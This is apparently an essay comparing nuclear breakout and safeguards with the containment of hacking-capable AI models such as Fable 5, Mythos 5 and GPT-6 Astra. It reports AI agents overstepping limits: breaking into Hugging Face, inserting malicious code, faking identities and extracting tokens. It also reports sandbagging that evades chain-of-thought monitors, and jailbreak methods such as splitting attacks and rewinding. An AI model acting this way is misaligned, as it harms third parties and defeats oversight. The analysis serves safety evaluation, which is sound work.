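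The accounts still do not balance. For 2025 the Cabinet Office lists 3.2 kg of plutonium at the reprocessing plants as "material unaccounted for", the difference between the recorded and measured stock. Measurement error or powder sticking to equipment can cause such a difference. The amount is less than half a significant quantity, but the plants were idle. At an output of 3.2 tons a year, a 1% error would be 32 kg, or four significant quantities. Inspectors at a busy plant therefore need cameras, seals and their own instruments as well as accounts.

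Only treaty obligations, inspections, and a national policy against possessing, producing or admitting nuclear weapons keep Japan from using its plutonium in weapons; there is no physical barrier. Xinhua, citing Japanese media, reports in *Japan mulls allowing nuclear weapons entry in emergencies in security policy review* (2026) that the government is considering an exception to that policy. The exception would let nuclear weapons into the country in an emergency but would not permit Japan to make them. Still, a cabinet can revise a policy much faster than anyone can build or dismantle a reprocessing plant.

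### How South Africa proved that its declaration was complete

South Africa made highly enriched uranium at a pilot facility called the Y Plant. By the end of the programme it had six finished bombs and a seventh partly built, according to South African History Online. The government closed the plant in February 1990. Dismantling began in July 1990, according to an account by the analyst David Albright quoted by Nuclear Weapon Archive. By 6 September 1991, workers had taken all the enriched uranium out of the weapons, melted it down and returned it to the state's Atomic Energy Corporation. Ten days later South Africa concluded a safeguards agreement with the IAEA.

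South Africa did not at first disclose its bombs. The Non-Proliferation Treaty required it to account for its nuclear material but not to reveal past weapons work. The head of the Atomic Energy Corporation later said that the government had feared confrontational inspections like those in Iraq. Inspectors soon suspected a weapons programme because the corporation had a large store of weapons-grade uranium metal. President F. W. de Klerk disclosed the programme on 24 March 1993, eighteen months after the safeguards agreement.

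By then the IAEA's member states had made the unusual request that it verify that South Africa had declared everything. The IAEA responded with its *Report on the completeness of the inventory of South Africa's nuclear installations* (1992). Inspectors call a declaration correct if the listed items are where the state says they are, and complete if nothing is missing from the list. Completeness is much harder to check, because inspectors cannot count material that nobody has shown them.

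They could, however, work out how much enriched uranium ought to exist. Enrichment neither creates nor destroys uranium, so everything fed into a plant must leave as product or waste (known as tails), apart from small losses. The same is true of the U-235 alone, which gives:

product = feed × (feed enrichment − tails enrichment) ÷ (product enrichment − tails enrichment)

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a plant took in 100 tons of natural uranium at 0.71% U-235 and made 90% enriched product. It produced about 290 kg if the leftover waste, called tails, contains 0.45% U-235, but about 324 kg if the tails contain 0.42%. The difference of about 33 kg is more than one significant quantity, so an error of 0.03 percentage points in measuring old tails could hide enough material for a bomb.

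The IAEA's early calculations for the Y Plant showed an apparent discrepancy in U-235, so inspectors needed separate evidence of how the plant had run. Von Baeckmann, Dillon and Perricos, who worked on safeguards at the IAEA, write that inspectors examined accounting records from the period and relied on South African officials for access to closed installations and operating archives. Such archives can show when equipment was running, which puts an upper limit on how much it could have produced. After de Klerk's announcement, the inspectors also had to establish what had happened to the weapons. The IAEA concluded in 1993 that the declared stock of highly enriched uranium was consistent with what the plant could have made.

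That result depended on South Africa's cooperation and on the survival of the relevant records. The government destroyed an estimated 12,000 documents about the weapons programme, which left large gaps in the historical record. South African History Online links the destruction to preventing a later government from rebuilding the bombs. A state that wants credit for disarming should destroy its weapon designs, which makes rebuilding harder, but keep its production records, because destroying those mainly makes verification harder.

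South Africa's rollback was also partial. The country dismantled its weapons and closed the plant that had made their uranium, but it kept the uranium in storage, under inspection. The people who had designed and built the bombs still knew how to do so. Nobody can inspect or dismantle that knowledge, although it may fade. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi argued in 1995 that much weapons skill is tacit, meaning that people learn it by practice and cannot fully write it down. If so, a country loses some of its latent capability as its experienced staff retire.

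### Hedging and leverage

Many states that give up a weapons programme keep the option of restarting it. In *Never Say Never Again* (2002), Ariel Levite called this hedging, a strategy of maintaining, or appearing to maintain, the ability to acquire nuclear weapons within weeks to a few years. Levite treated Japan as the most prominent example. Whether a state is hedging depends on its intent, which outsiders have to infer.

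Matthew Fuhrmann and Benjamin Tkach avoided the problem of intent in *Almost Nuclear* (2015) by counting plants. Their dataset covers enrichment and reprocessing facilities in 32 countries from 1939 to 2012. It let researchers test whether latency changes how states treat each other, and the results conflict. In *The Benefits and Burdens of Nuclear Latency* (2017), Rupal Mehta and Rachel Whitlark found that latency brings few of the bargaining benefits policymakers expect and has drawbacks because it attracts suspicion. In *Influence Without Arms* (2024), Fuhrmann found that latency strengthens deterrence and influence but can also provoke conflict and arms races.

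Cause and effect are hard to separate here because states in dangerous regions have more reason to acquire latency and would face more disputes with or without it. Counting plants also puts a small laboratory in the same category as a commercial factory unless the researcher separates them.

Tristan Volpe's *Leveraging Latency* (2023) offers a partial explanation for the mixed results. A state that uses latency as leverage threatens to build weapons unless it gets what it wants, and promises to stop if it does. Other states won't believe the threat if it has too little capability, or the promise if it has so much that it could quickly go back on its word. Leverage should therefore be greatest at some intermediate level of capability, and on this account a very short breakout time can weaken a state's bargaining position.

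An AI developer could hedge similarly by keeping a dangerous model in reserve while promising not to release it. But Volpe's theory applies only when one government makes both the threat and the promise, and with an AI agent, the party that promises restraint is often not the one that breaks out.

### Where the comparison with AI agents fails

The comparison is weakest on accounting for material. Stealing 8 kg of plutonium leaves a store 8 kg short, but copying a model's weights leaves the original file unchanged, so no balance of inputs and outputs can show how many copies exist. In *Three Lenses on the AI Revolution*, Makrehchi (2025) adds that nuclear fission needs rare materials and complex infrastructure, while AI models spread cheaply once their weights are out. Makrehchi concludes that governance must work at "software speed" and that traditional treaties may be too slow.

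Who breaks out also matters. IAEA safeguards are meant mainly to detect cheating by the state that owns the material, but at least four parties can get around the restrictions on an AI capability, and they leave different traces.

| Who breaks out | What they might do | Where a trace could appear |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | Widen access or turn off a classifier | Records of settings and approvals |
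| User | Find a jailbreak | Stored requests and outputs |
| Thief | Copy the weights | File-access records, outgoing network traffic |
| Agent | Leave its sandbox or obtain credentials | Network logs that the agent cannot edit |

A developer has a strong reason to help inspectors catch a thief but much less reason to help them examine its own decisions. An inspection system that relies only on developers' cooperation would therefore be weakest when the developer itself is under suspicion.

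Japan would need weeks to turn plutonium into weapon components even after a political decision, but a developer can lift some restrictions in seconds by changing a setting. To keep the margin positive, the developer would have to build in a delay, for example by requiring a second person's approval and a waiting period before the change takes effect.

Defenders of the comparison can reply that AI also leaves physical and organisational traces. Inspectors could examine logs, the use of computing power, and custody of the weights, meaning where the copies are, who can read them and who holds the encryption keys. They would be verifying how people handled the model, much as the Y Plant's archives helped to verify the plant's output. A developer could falsify logs, but inspectors could compare them with evidence that is harder to fake, such as electricity use or network traffic recorded by another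 company.

This reply holds for large activities but is much weaker for small ones. Suppose inspectors can account for 99% of the work done on a cluster of 10,000 AI chips (again an invented figure). The unexplained 1% equals 100 chips running all year, which could be plenty to run a stolen or unrestricted model. Accounting for computing power could reveal a big training run, but a single attack as small as GPT-6.2 Astra's on Zero Energy would be lost in the measurement error, as a few kilograms of plutonium could be at a busy reprocessing plant.

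Custody works best if it begins before the weights exist. Inspectors who had watched a model's storage from the start of training could be fairly confident that no copy had left through the channels they monitored. If they arrived a year later, they might confirm that every declared copy was secure and still be unable to show that the list was complete. Inspectors in South Africa faced the same completeness problem, but there was a physical limit on how much material could be missing.

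The closest AI equivalent to dismantling a bomb is deleting every copy of the weights. Removing only the dangerous skill would be less drastic, if the removal lasted. After deletion, the developer would still have its training data, code and staff, but it would have to train the model again, which could raise breakout time from seconds to weeks or months. One forgotten backup would undo that gain, and the capability stored in it would not fade with time as a retired weapons engineer's skills do.

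## Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5: one model released under two sets of permissions

Anthropic kept the hacking skill in its strongest models and restricted who could use it. In June 2026 it released the same model to the general public as Claude Fable 5, with filters on hacking requests, and to a small group of security organisations as Claude Mythos 5, with those filters lifted. Because the weights are identical, any difference in what the two will do for a user comes from permissions. OpenAI later split access to GPT-6 Astra in a similar way.

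Anthropic's system card for the two models gives an idea of how much the filters hold back. In one test, a model had to turn known crashes in an old version of Firefox into working attacks, with some of the browser's defences removed. Mythos 5 succeeded in 88.4% of attempts. Claude Opus 4.8, the weaker model that takes over when Fable 5's filters block a request, succeeded in 8.8%. On this task, a Fable user who got past the filters would be about ten times as likely to succeed as one whose requests went to Opus 4.8.

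### Release, recall and return

The first model of this class was Claude Mythos Preview, whose system card Anthropic published on 7 April 2026. Anthropic did not offer the model to the public, but gave it to launch partners and more than 40 other organisations for defensive use through Project Glasswing. The model had already found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and web browser, and Anthropic expected other developers to reach the same level soon.

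| Date in 2026 | Event | Days since previous event |
|---|---|---|
| 7 April | Anthropic restricts Mythos Preview to selected organisations | – |
| 9 June | Anthropic releases Fable 5 to the public and Mythos 5 to vetted partners | 63 |
| 12 June | The US government issues an export-control order, and Anthropic suspends both models | 3 |
| 26 June | The government approves Mythos 5 for some US organisations | 14 |
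| 30 June | The government lifts the controls | 4 |
| 1 July | Fable 5 returns | 1 |

Defenders therefore had nine weeks with Mythos Preview before the public got any model of its class. Fable 5 was then available for three days before becoming unavailable for 19 days.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the order arrived at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on a Friday. It barred all foreign nationals from both models, inside or outside the United States, including Anthropic's foreign employees. Anthropic couldn't reliably check users' nationality in real time, so the only way to comply was to switch the models off for everyone. The law firm Greenberg Traurig described the order as the first known US use of export controls of this kind in *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*.

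Mythos 5, the less restricted version, returned to a set of US organisations after the approval of 26 June, while Fable 5, the filtered version, stayed offline until July. The government apparently trusted a known group of users more than it trusted a filter.

### The classifier and its safety margin

A probe, which is a small detector that reads the model's internal activity, screens every conversation with Fable 5. It passes anything suspicious to a separate language model, which uses the probe's result in deciding whether to block the conversation. Anthropic trained this second classifier on examples of harmful hacking exchanges and on attacks from its automated red team. The company gave extra weight to long agent tasks because they make large-scale abuse possible.

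When the classifier blocks a request in Anthropic's own apps, Opus 4.8 answers instead and the user sees a notice. Developers who connect their own software to the model get a refusal unless they have set up a fallback (Anthropic, 2026). In the launch announcement, Anthropic reported that the filters triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. That average covers all users, including many who never ask about security. People who do security work see far more blocks, and Anthropic warns them on its help pages to expect high fallback rates even for routine tasks.

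The filter works very well against users who don't try to hide what they are doing. On ExploitBench it flagged 407 of 410 episodes, after an average of 27 turns. Anthropic found that blocking kept Fable 5 from making any progress on its cyber tests, so the turns before the flag were presumably preparation.

A filter this strict also blocks a lot of harmless work, partly by design. Anthropic sorts cyber requests into four categories:

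- prohibited uses, such as writing ransomware
- high-risk dual use, such as penetration testing or developing exploits, which a hired professional and a criminal might both request
- low-risk dual use, such as finding flaws that other tools can already find
- benign use, such as debugging.

Fable 5's classifiers are meant to block all prohibited and high-risk requests. They also deliberately block a large share of low-risk requests and some benign ones. Anthropic calls this over-blocking the "safety margin" and made it wider for Fable 5 than for any earlier model.

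An invented example shows what a wider margin costs. Suppose a million security-related requests arrive, of which 1,000 are harmful:

| Setting (invented) | Harmful requests blocked | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow margin: catches 95% of harmful and 2% of harmless requests | 950 | 19,980 |
| Wide margin: catches 99% of harmful and 10% of harmless requests | 990 | 99,900 |

The wide setting stops 40 more harmful requests and about 80,000 more harmless ones, or roughly 2,000 harmless requests for each harmful one. That could still be a good trade if one of the 40 would have led to a serious attack. *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, a commentary on the release, defends the trade by pointing out that, without the filters, the public would have been using Opus all the time. This defense is fair for most customers but weaker for security professionals, who lose the model's help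 on the work where it is furthest ahead.

The safety margin also gives some protection against jailbreaks. A jailbreak that is only slightly effective against the classifier will mostly release requests from the over-blocked band, which were probably harmless anyway. The safety margin can also lengthen the containment margin if an attacker has to get through that band before reaching something dangerous and Anthropic notices in time. Neither benefit is guaranteed, because Anthropic describes narrow jailbreaks that unlock one harmful behaviour while leaving the rest blocked.

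### How hard the filters are to break

Anthropic's best-known evidence is a public bug bounty that paid people for successful jailbreaks. By 5 June it had drawn about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic thinks took around 1,000 hours. The launch announcement described this as "over 1,000 hours of testing". Nobody found a universal jailbreak, and only two attempts succeeded, each on a single task.

The figure of 100,000 attempts in 1,000 hours is less impressive than it seems. It works out to one attempt every 36 seconds, so many must have been quick tries. Participants were also attacking Opus 4.8 with similar filters. A private contest on Fable 5 itself received only 2,000 submissions, none successful. Participants could not automate their attacks through Anthropic's programming interface or rewind a conversation after a block.

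An attacker's ability to rewind seems to matter. SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* reports that Anthropic built an automated attacker that could rewind and try again over 400 turns. The attacker succeeded 5.4% of the time against Fable 5 and 56.6% of the time against Opus 4.8. Most of the tasks were simple, and Anthropic had seen no successful jailbreak on more complex and realistic ones. Fable 5 resisted far more of the attacks than Opus 4.8 did, but the filter was already letting some through.

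AISI tested the final version of Fable 5's cyber filters and shared interim findings, which Anthropic printed in the system card. Within a few hours, its testers had a jailbreak that got answers to single questions about finding and exploiting flaws. After about two more days, they had extended it to agent tasks, where it sometimes allowed several harmful steps in a row. The testers could not yet get the model to complete long attacks reliably, and were still trying when Anthropic released it. Anthropic expected the filters to hold for "several days of continuous attack" by top experts.

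The usual evidence that safeguards are improving is AISI's finding that experts needed forty times as much effort to break one system as to break another released six months earlier. But both tests concerned biological misuse, which AISI describes as one of the most heavily defended areas. The ratio also compares different kinds of work, because the testers broke the older system with a publicly known method and had to invent one for the newer system.

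Later figures for cyber misuse are mixed. The Decoder reports that AISI took six hours to develop a jailbreak of GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. AISI's Xander Davies said in his talk *State of Jailbreaks* that jailbreaking the latest models takes between 30 minutes and five hours, depending on the company. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, the successor to Fable 5, reports that an outside firm, Trajectory Labs, worked for about 74 hours without finding a universal jailbreak.

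| System | Type of misuse | Testers' time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older system in AISI's comparison | Biological | 10 minutes | Universal jailbreak by a known method |
| Newer system in AISI's comparison | Biological | Over 7 hours | New universal jailbreak |
| GPT-5.5 | Cyber | 6 hours | Universal jailbreak, including agent tasks |
| Fable 5 | Cyber | A few hours | Answers to single questions |
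| Fable 5 | Cyber | About 2 more days | Some steps of agent tasks |
| Fable 5.1 | Cyber | About 74 hours | No universal jailbreak |

These figures are not a basis for ranking the systems. AISI warned that its time on Fable 5 did not measure relative robustness, because the testing window was short and its staff had to adapt their methods to long agent tasks.

Expert hours measure how much skilled work one team needed to get a particular result from one version of a system. They do not show how long a novice would take, which AISI expects to be far longer. They also do not measure harm, since a model can comply with a dangerous request and give an answer that is wrong or that a novice cannot use. Finally, they do not account for the chance that a real attacker might be detected and lose an account halfway through, which presumably would not happen to a red team working by agreement.

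An unsuccessful search gives only a lower bound on the average time needed to find a universal jailbreak. If every hour of work had the same chance of producing one, 1,000 hours without success would rule out an average below about 330 hours, at 95% confidence (1,000 ÷ 3). The same calculation for 74 hours rules out only averages below about 25 hours. But the chance isn't constant, because attackers learn as they go. One good team could achieve more in its second week than a hundred strangers do in their first hour, which may be why AISI got further in days than the bounty did in 1,000 hours.

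Trajectory Labs also found a way around the filter without a jailbreak in the usual sense. In ten cases, its testers split an attack into requests that each looked harmless and that Anthropic's policy allowed. Four of these cases ended in a working exploit, but each time a weaker model had to supply the critical steps, and Anthropic expects that weaker models could have done as well alone. A filter that judges one conversation at a time is poorly suited to catching such attacks. Partly for this reason, Anthropic now keeps all traffic on these models for 30 days so that it can look for attacks spread over many requests. The retention period limits how far back investigators can look, but does not show how soon they would notice an attack.

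### The dispute over the June bypass

The government acted after learning that Amazon researchers had used prompts to bypass Fable 5's safeguards. The model identified several software flaws and wrote code showing how to exploit one of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) and the administration agree on these facts but on little else.

Fox Business' *Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models* reports administration officials' claim that Amazon and five other companies had found a workaround that gave access to the full cyber abilities of the more advanced model. If so, the difference between Fable 5 and Mythos 5 had disappeared within three days of release. A senior official also complained that Anthropic had not taken the request for a fix seriously enough. Several of Fox's sources said the government had told Anthropic that this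 release would be the first test of a new executive order on AI. A source close to Anthropic denied that the company had refused to fix anything, and said that in the first call officials gave no details and only asked it to withdraw Fable 5 within 90 minutes.

Anthropic replied that the bypass had released nothing dangerous. It tested other models on the same flaws, and several weaker ones, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could also find them. Every model it tested, even the small Claude Haiku 4.5, could write the same exploit demonstration. On this account, the researchers had entered the safety margin but had not reached the dangerous capabilities beyond it. The security researcher Katie Moussouris took a similar view, telling The Atlantic that this was just "the model working as intended" for cyberdefence (quoted in Willison, 2026).

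Anthropic's tests are good evidence that the outputs in Amazon's report gave attackers nothing new. They are weaker evidence about what further use of the same technique could have produced, because one report shows only some of what a jailbreak can do. Anthropic's account also changed slightly. Its 12 June statement mentioned only the identification of minor, already known flaws, and Anthropic first mentioned the exploit code 18 days later.

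The government's claim is harder to assess. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that the government has not published the order, and Fox's sources were unnamed. The Commerce Department's own testing body, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, later examined both the original and the revised filters. Anthropic says the Center's researchers agreed both were extraordinarily strong. That assessment is hard to reconcile with a workaround that unlocked everything, so on the public evidence Anthropic's account is more convincing.

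Even a harmless bypass tests how fast people react. The researchers got past the filter in three days at most, and the government learned of it quickly because they weren't trying to hide it. A criminal would have kept quiet, so we can't use the episode to estimate how long it would take to detect a real attack.

Anthropic suspended both models on the day the order arrived, but a repaired filter that satisfied the government was not ready until 30 June, 18 days later. The new classifier blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time, but it also flags harmless coding requests more often. The 18 days include negotiations, and the technical work may have taken much less. But if experts can break the filters in several days, as Anthropic expects, a repair that takes close to 18 days would leave a negative containment margin unless Anthropic withdrew the model in the meantime. Withdrawal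 is quick because Anthropic hosts the model, but it also cuts off every legitimate user.

Anthropic objected that a general standard of recalling models over one narrow jailbreak would essentially halt new releases across the industry. It agreed that governments should be able to block unsafe releases, but wanted them to do so through a transparent process set out in law. The officials objected mostly to how Anthropic had responded. A common way of grading jailbreaks might have helped both sides.

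### Four criteria for jailbreak severity

Anthropic proposed such a scale when it restored Fable 5, and is drafting it with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other Glasswing partners. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* compares it to the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, which security teams use to decide which software flaws to fix first. The draft scores a jailbreak on four criteria:

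- **Capability gain:** how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond tools that are already available, including weaker AI models.
- **Breadth:** how many different offensive tasks the same technique works on. A technique that works on a single flaw scores zero.
- **Ease of weaponisation:** how little effort and skill an attacker who already knows the technique needs to turn it into a working attack.
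- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could learn the technique. A published method gets full marks, while one that took months of specialist work, or that a trusted reporter has kept confidential, gets zero.

The total determines a level from 0 (informational) to 4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below. Reviewers can raise the level but cannot lower it. If capability gain is zero, scoring stops and the jailbreak is rated informational, however broad or easy it is.

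By Anthropic's account, other models could do everything in the report, so that rule would have settled the June case. By the officials' account, the same jailbreak would have scored high on both capability gain and breadth. The two sides would still have disagreed, but they could have tested what Fable 5 could do after the bypass that other available models could not.

The baseline for capability gain moves over time. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a software flaw that became public in December 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover it then would have been serious, but every scanner now detects the flaw, so the same behaviour would score zero. A moving baseline makes sense for one known flaw, but less sense for a general skill such as breaking into networks. If several companies release models with that skill, a jailbreak of any one of them adds little to what attackers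 can already get from the others, so each jailbreak could score low while the total danger rises. The companies drafting the scale also sell or host such models, which gives them an interest in low scores.

The draft is an incomplete guide to the containment margin because no criterion covers how long a jailbreak would go unnoticed. Ease and discoverability affect only how soon it leads to an attack. Response time counts only as a possible reason to raise the severity level, when the developer has no fix available soon. Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary fixes as soon as it confirms a jailbreak of the most severe class, and is setting up a team to watch the main reporting channels around the clock. Both measures speed up the response to a reported jailbreak but don't help with one that nobody reports.

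### Looser filters, then a pause

Anthropic narrowed the filters over the summer. It updated the biology classifier on 6 August, and on 1 September it released Fable 5.1, which lets any customer search source code for flaws and blocks fewer harmless requests than Fable 5 did at launch. Fable 5.1 still blocks searches for flaws in compiled programs, because attackers often lack the source code and defenders usually have it. Current policy allows some inputs that demonstrate a flaw. So 81 days after the export-control order, Anthropic was openly offering much of what Fable 5 had done in the Amazon report.

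The model behind the filter had meanwhile become more capable. Mythos 5.1, the less restricted version of the same model, succeeded in 98% of attempts on the Firefox test, up from 88.4%. Anthropic's automated attacker did about as well against Fable 5.1 as against Fable 5, which suggests that allowing more defensive work had not made the filter easier to break. But a successful jailbreak would now give an attacker access to a more capable model, so the risk was greater even if the filter was equally robust.

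By December the Fable line had reached version 5.2. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable models* explains that requests for offensive hacking techniques still go to Opus 4.8, while blocked biology requests go to the newer Opus 5. The classifiers also check files, web pages and anything else the model reads. Anthropic charges for some blocked requests to make coordinated attacks on the classifiers more expensive, but only where false alarms are rarest. It waives the charge for hacking requests that the classifiers block before the model answers.

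On 30 November Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026) that the company had paused general release of new frontier models until its misuse filters improve. Amodei said no incident had prompted the company's decisions, but Anthropic evidently doubts that its present filters are good enough for a stronger model. The pause denies the public permission to use new frontier models but doesn't remove the capabilities of any that Anthropic has already trained, so the security of the weights and the conduct of staff with access matter more during the pause.

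Amodei also announced that Anthropic would delay the main training run of its next model by at least six weeks, until January, to improve security and alignment. As an experiment, the company will wait 14 days before using each new frontier model for research into making models more capable. Unlike a filter, a training delay postpones the capability itself, but *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), from the AI Futures Project, estimates that the six weeks would postpone dangerous capabilities by a median of only two to three days.

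## GPT-6 Astra: releasing a model rated critical for cyber risk

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, two days after announcing that the model's hacking ability had reached the Critical level of its Preparedness Framework. The framework, first published in December 2023, requires stronger safeguards for Critical models both during development and before release. Astra was the first model to reach that level. Because OpenAI had acknowledged the capability, it could defend the release only by pointing to its safeguards and to how Astra tends to behave.

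### The Critical threshold and the evidence for it

OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) sets out two conditions, either of which makes a model Critical. The model can find unknown flaws and turn them into working attacks "in many hardened real-world critical systems without human intervention", or it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target from start to finish, given only a general goal.

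Astra's perfect score on ExploitBench may overstate its ability, because the test uses flaws that were already public and that Astra may have seen in training. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes a task in which Astra failed to exploit the assigned flaw, recalled a different published one, and exploited that instead. OpenAI therefore built a second test from 20 serious flaws in V8, a widely used JavaScript engine, that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra succeeded 31.5% of the time, compared with 5.5% for GPT-6 Sol, a cheaper model in the same family. Astra also found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. It had Daybreak Blue permissions in both tests.

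OpenAI's own experts also had Astra try to attack a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. They gave it source code, common research tools and up to 64 helper agents, but no advice. After 29 hours it had a working attack on the browser, but the experts then found that their copy lacked some of the public version's protections. Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt the attack to the public version. On the operating system, it went from an ordinary user's access to full control within 12 hours.

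Irregular, a security firm that tested Astra for OpenAI, got more mixed results. Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges on real software and hardware, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol, and found serious flaws in browsers, phones and cloud databases. But it failed against fully hardened targets and solved none of the seven hardest challenges. Irregular's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* concludes that offensive use could pose a meaningful risk to real systems.

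One browser and one operating system may not count as "many" systems, and Irregular's results make the first condition look borderline. The two sets of tests may have used different standards for "hardened", or Astra may have done better for OpenAI because it had more helpers and more time. Either way, OpenAI was probably right not to wait for stronger proof. Rating the model Critical too early would mean some unnecessary blocks for customers, but rating it too late could mean releasing it with safeguards designed for a weaker model.

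### From first warning to release

On 7 August OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical capability in Astra, a conclusion it had reached the night before. It paused any internal work with Astra that did not yet meet new security rules. These rules included isolated test environments, stronger protection for the weights, and monitoring of everything Astra did as an agent.

OpenAI had already held back some training for a separate reason. In July, agents running one of its cyber tests broke into the AI company Hugging Face, and OpenAI responded by pausing some frontier training for two weeks. It held back larger runs for future versions of Astra for longer, and restarted the biggest paused run on 28 August. The Critical designation came on 1 September. On 3 September OpenAI began releasing Astra to a limited set of organisations, and planned to add paying ChatGPT users and outside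 developers over the following days.

OpenAI released Astra 27 days after its first warning, but only two days after formally designating the model critical. Holding back the training run delayed capability growth in later models, and OpenAI lifted that hold four days before the designation. Outside testers had little time. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, had three days with a near-final version, and AISI could not complete its tests of how well monitors catch Astra when it works as an agent.

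### The argument against misuse

OpenAI identified two ways Astra could cause severe cyber harm: a malicious person could use it, or the model could take harmful action that nobody had authorised.

OpenAI's first barrier against malicious users is training the model to refuse harmful requests. Astra refused 91.5% of a fixed set of cyber jailbreak prompts, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. The comparison is somewhat unfair to Sol, because OpenAI's automated attackers had written the prompts to defeat earlier models. But half the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to train Astra, so memorisation does not explain all of the improvement.

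Refusals at this rate would be poor protection on their own. If an attacker tried ten prompts and each had an independent 8.5% chance of success, at least one would work 59% of the time (1 − 0.915¹⁰). Real attempts are not independent, since a model that refuses one version of a request will probably refuse similar ones, but an attacker can also learn from each refusal.

OpenAI tested the refusals without its other barriers. In some higher-risk uses, probes like those on Fable 5 can pause Astra's reply while a separate check decides whether to block it. Another system scans every conversation. A fast filter picks out the ones on cyber topics, and a slower reasoning model then assesses them. OpenAI also makes Astra refuse more requests from accounts that look risky, and it can suspend those accounts.

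OpenAI tested these layers together by running automated searches for jailbreaks. One measured part of this work used about 200,000 hours of computing time on an A100-class AI chip. The searches found new jailbreaks that produced help with exploits, and OpenAI added defences against them. Four outside firms found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked each request.

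OpenAI accepts that some universal jailbreaks probably exist, and aims to make finding them take a lot of time and resources. This is a claim about breakout time, but the published figures can't be converted into days. OpenAI's searchers could read the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, which would have made them faster than an outsider. But outsiders may think of methods that an automated search would not try.

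Staged access is the last part of the misuse argument. OpenAI measured how often the models completed security tasks with default permissions and with Daybreak Blue:

| Task | GPT-5.6 Sol, default | GPT-5.6 Sol, Daybreak Blue | Astra, default | Astra, Daybreak Blue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Writing an exploit to prove that a flaw is real | 5% | 90% | 2.4% | 92% |
| Playing the attacker in a security exercise | 8% | 66% | 7.4% | 76.9% |

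Daybreak Blue raises Astra's completion rate for exploits about 38-fold. Some limits remain, since Astra with Daybreak Blue fully completed only 3.5% of requests in a separate test of advanced cyber work. But an attacker who takes over a Daybreak Blue account does not need a jailbreak for much of this work. OpenAI lists compromised trusted accounts among the threats it considered, and individual members must turn on extra account security to use the programme. For this route, breakout time is roughly the time it takes to steal an account or pass OpenAI's checks under false pretences.

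### The argument against unauthorised action

OpenAI's main evidence that Astra will not attack on its own initiative is the decoy test, in which GPT-5.6 Sol targeted the decoys 56% of the time and Astra never did. The tasks were the hardest in ExploitGym, a set of hacking exercises, and each decoy held a second copy of the answer. Astra solved only 1.3% of the tasks legitimately, so in nearly every run it failed without trying the decoys, which were an easier but forbidden route to the answer. OpenAI designed the test after the Hugging Face intrusion and says it did not train Astra on such decoys. It also warns that two decoy services are limited evidence of how Astra would behave in other situations.

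Astra was less careful about smaller barriers. When it met an access-denied error or a similar warning in simulated office work, it looked for a way around in 19% of runs, compared with 64% for Sol. OpenAI also replayed 54,218 coding tasks from its own staff and flagged serious misbehaviour by Astra in 34 of them, compared with 73 for Sol. In one flagged task, Astra was supposed to investigate duplicate notifications, and it extracted a secret token from a running service and used it to read Slack messages. Such flags were rare, but at the same rate a million similar tasks would produce about 630 of them.

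AISI's results were less favourable. It simulated difficult cyber tests in which somebody seemed to have left internet access on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the task, for example by slipping malicious code into an open-source project or creating fake identities to win its maintainers' trust. When the instructions more explicitly ruled out using the internet, it did so in 2 of 500 runs. AISI reported on 28 September that Astra went beyond the task more often than previous OpenAI models.

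This complicates OpenAI's claim that Astra is better aligned than Sol. Astra often considered that the environment might be simulated, and the result is less worrying if it attacks only when the environment really is simulated. However, AISI pointed out that in earlier incidents, models from other developers had wrongly called parts of a real environment simulated before attacking. The drop from 60 cases to 2 suggests that a clear written limit helps a great deal. A safety case that relies on Astra's good behaviour should therefore state what instructions the agent will have.

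OpenAI's second layer is a monitor that reads Astra's actions and its chain of thought, the reasoning the model writes before it acts. The monitor can pause or end a conversation, but it runs alongside the agent and does not approve each step in advance, so OpenAI warns that harm can occur before the monitor intervenes. For some requests from outside software, the monitor can send an alert but cannot automatically stop the agent, so the response time depends on how quickly the customer reads the alert.

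### Sandbagging, hidden reasoning and suspicion of tests

Behavioural tests are useful only if the model behaves the same way when nobody is testing it, and monitors only if its reasoning reveals what it is doing. OpenAI's own findings cast some doubt on both conditions.

OpenAI studied sandbagging by telling Astra and Sol to do badly on multiple-choice questions about dangerous knowledge. Both complied, and accuracy fell from 84.8% to 68.9%. When OpenAI also told them to avoid detection, a monitor reading the chain of thought caught nearly all of Sol's deliberate errors but fewer than 11% of Astra's. On software tasks, it caught none of Astra's. The first stage of OpenAI's production monitor, which also reads actions, caught 2.1% on the software tasks and almost none on the questions. OpenAI concluded that it would probably not catch covert sandbagging reliably.

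These results could undermine conclusions that depend on Astra failing tests, including OpenAI's judgements that it is below Critical in biology and below the lower High threshold in AI self-improvement. They do not weaken the Critical cyber rating, which rests on Astra's successes. OpenAI had to instruct Astra to sandbag in these tests. When OpenAI told Astra that a monitor was reading its reasoning but did not tell it to evade detection, Astra did not hide the sandbagging.

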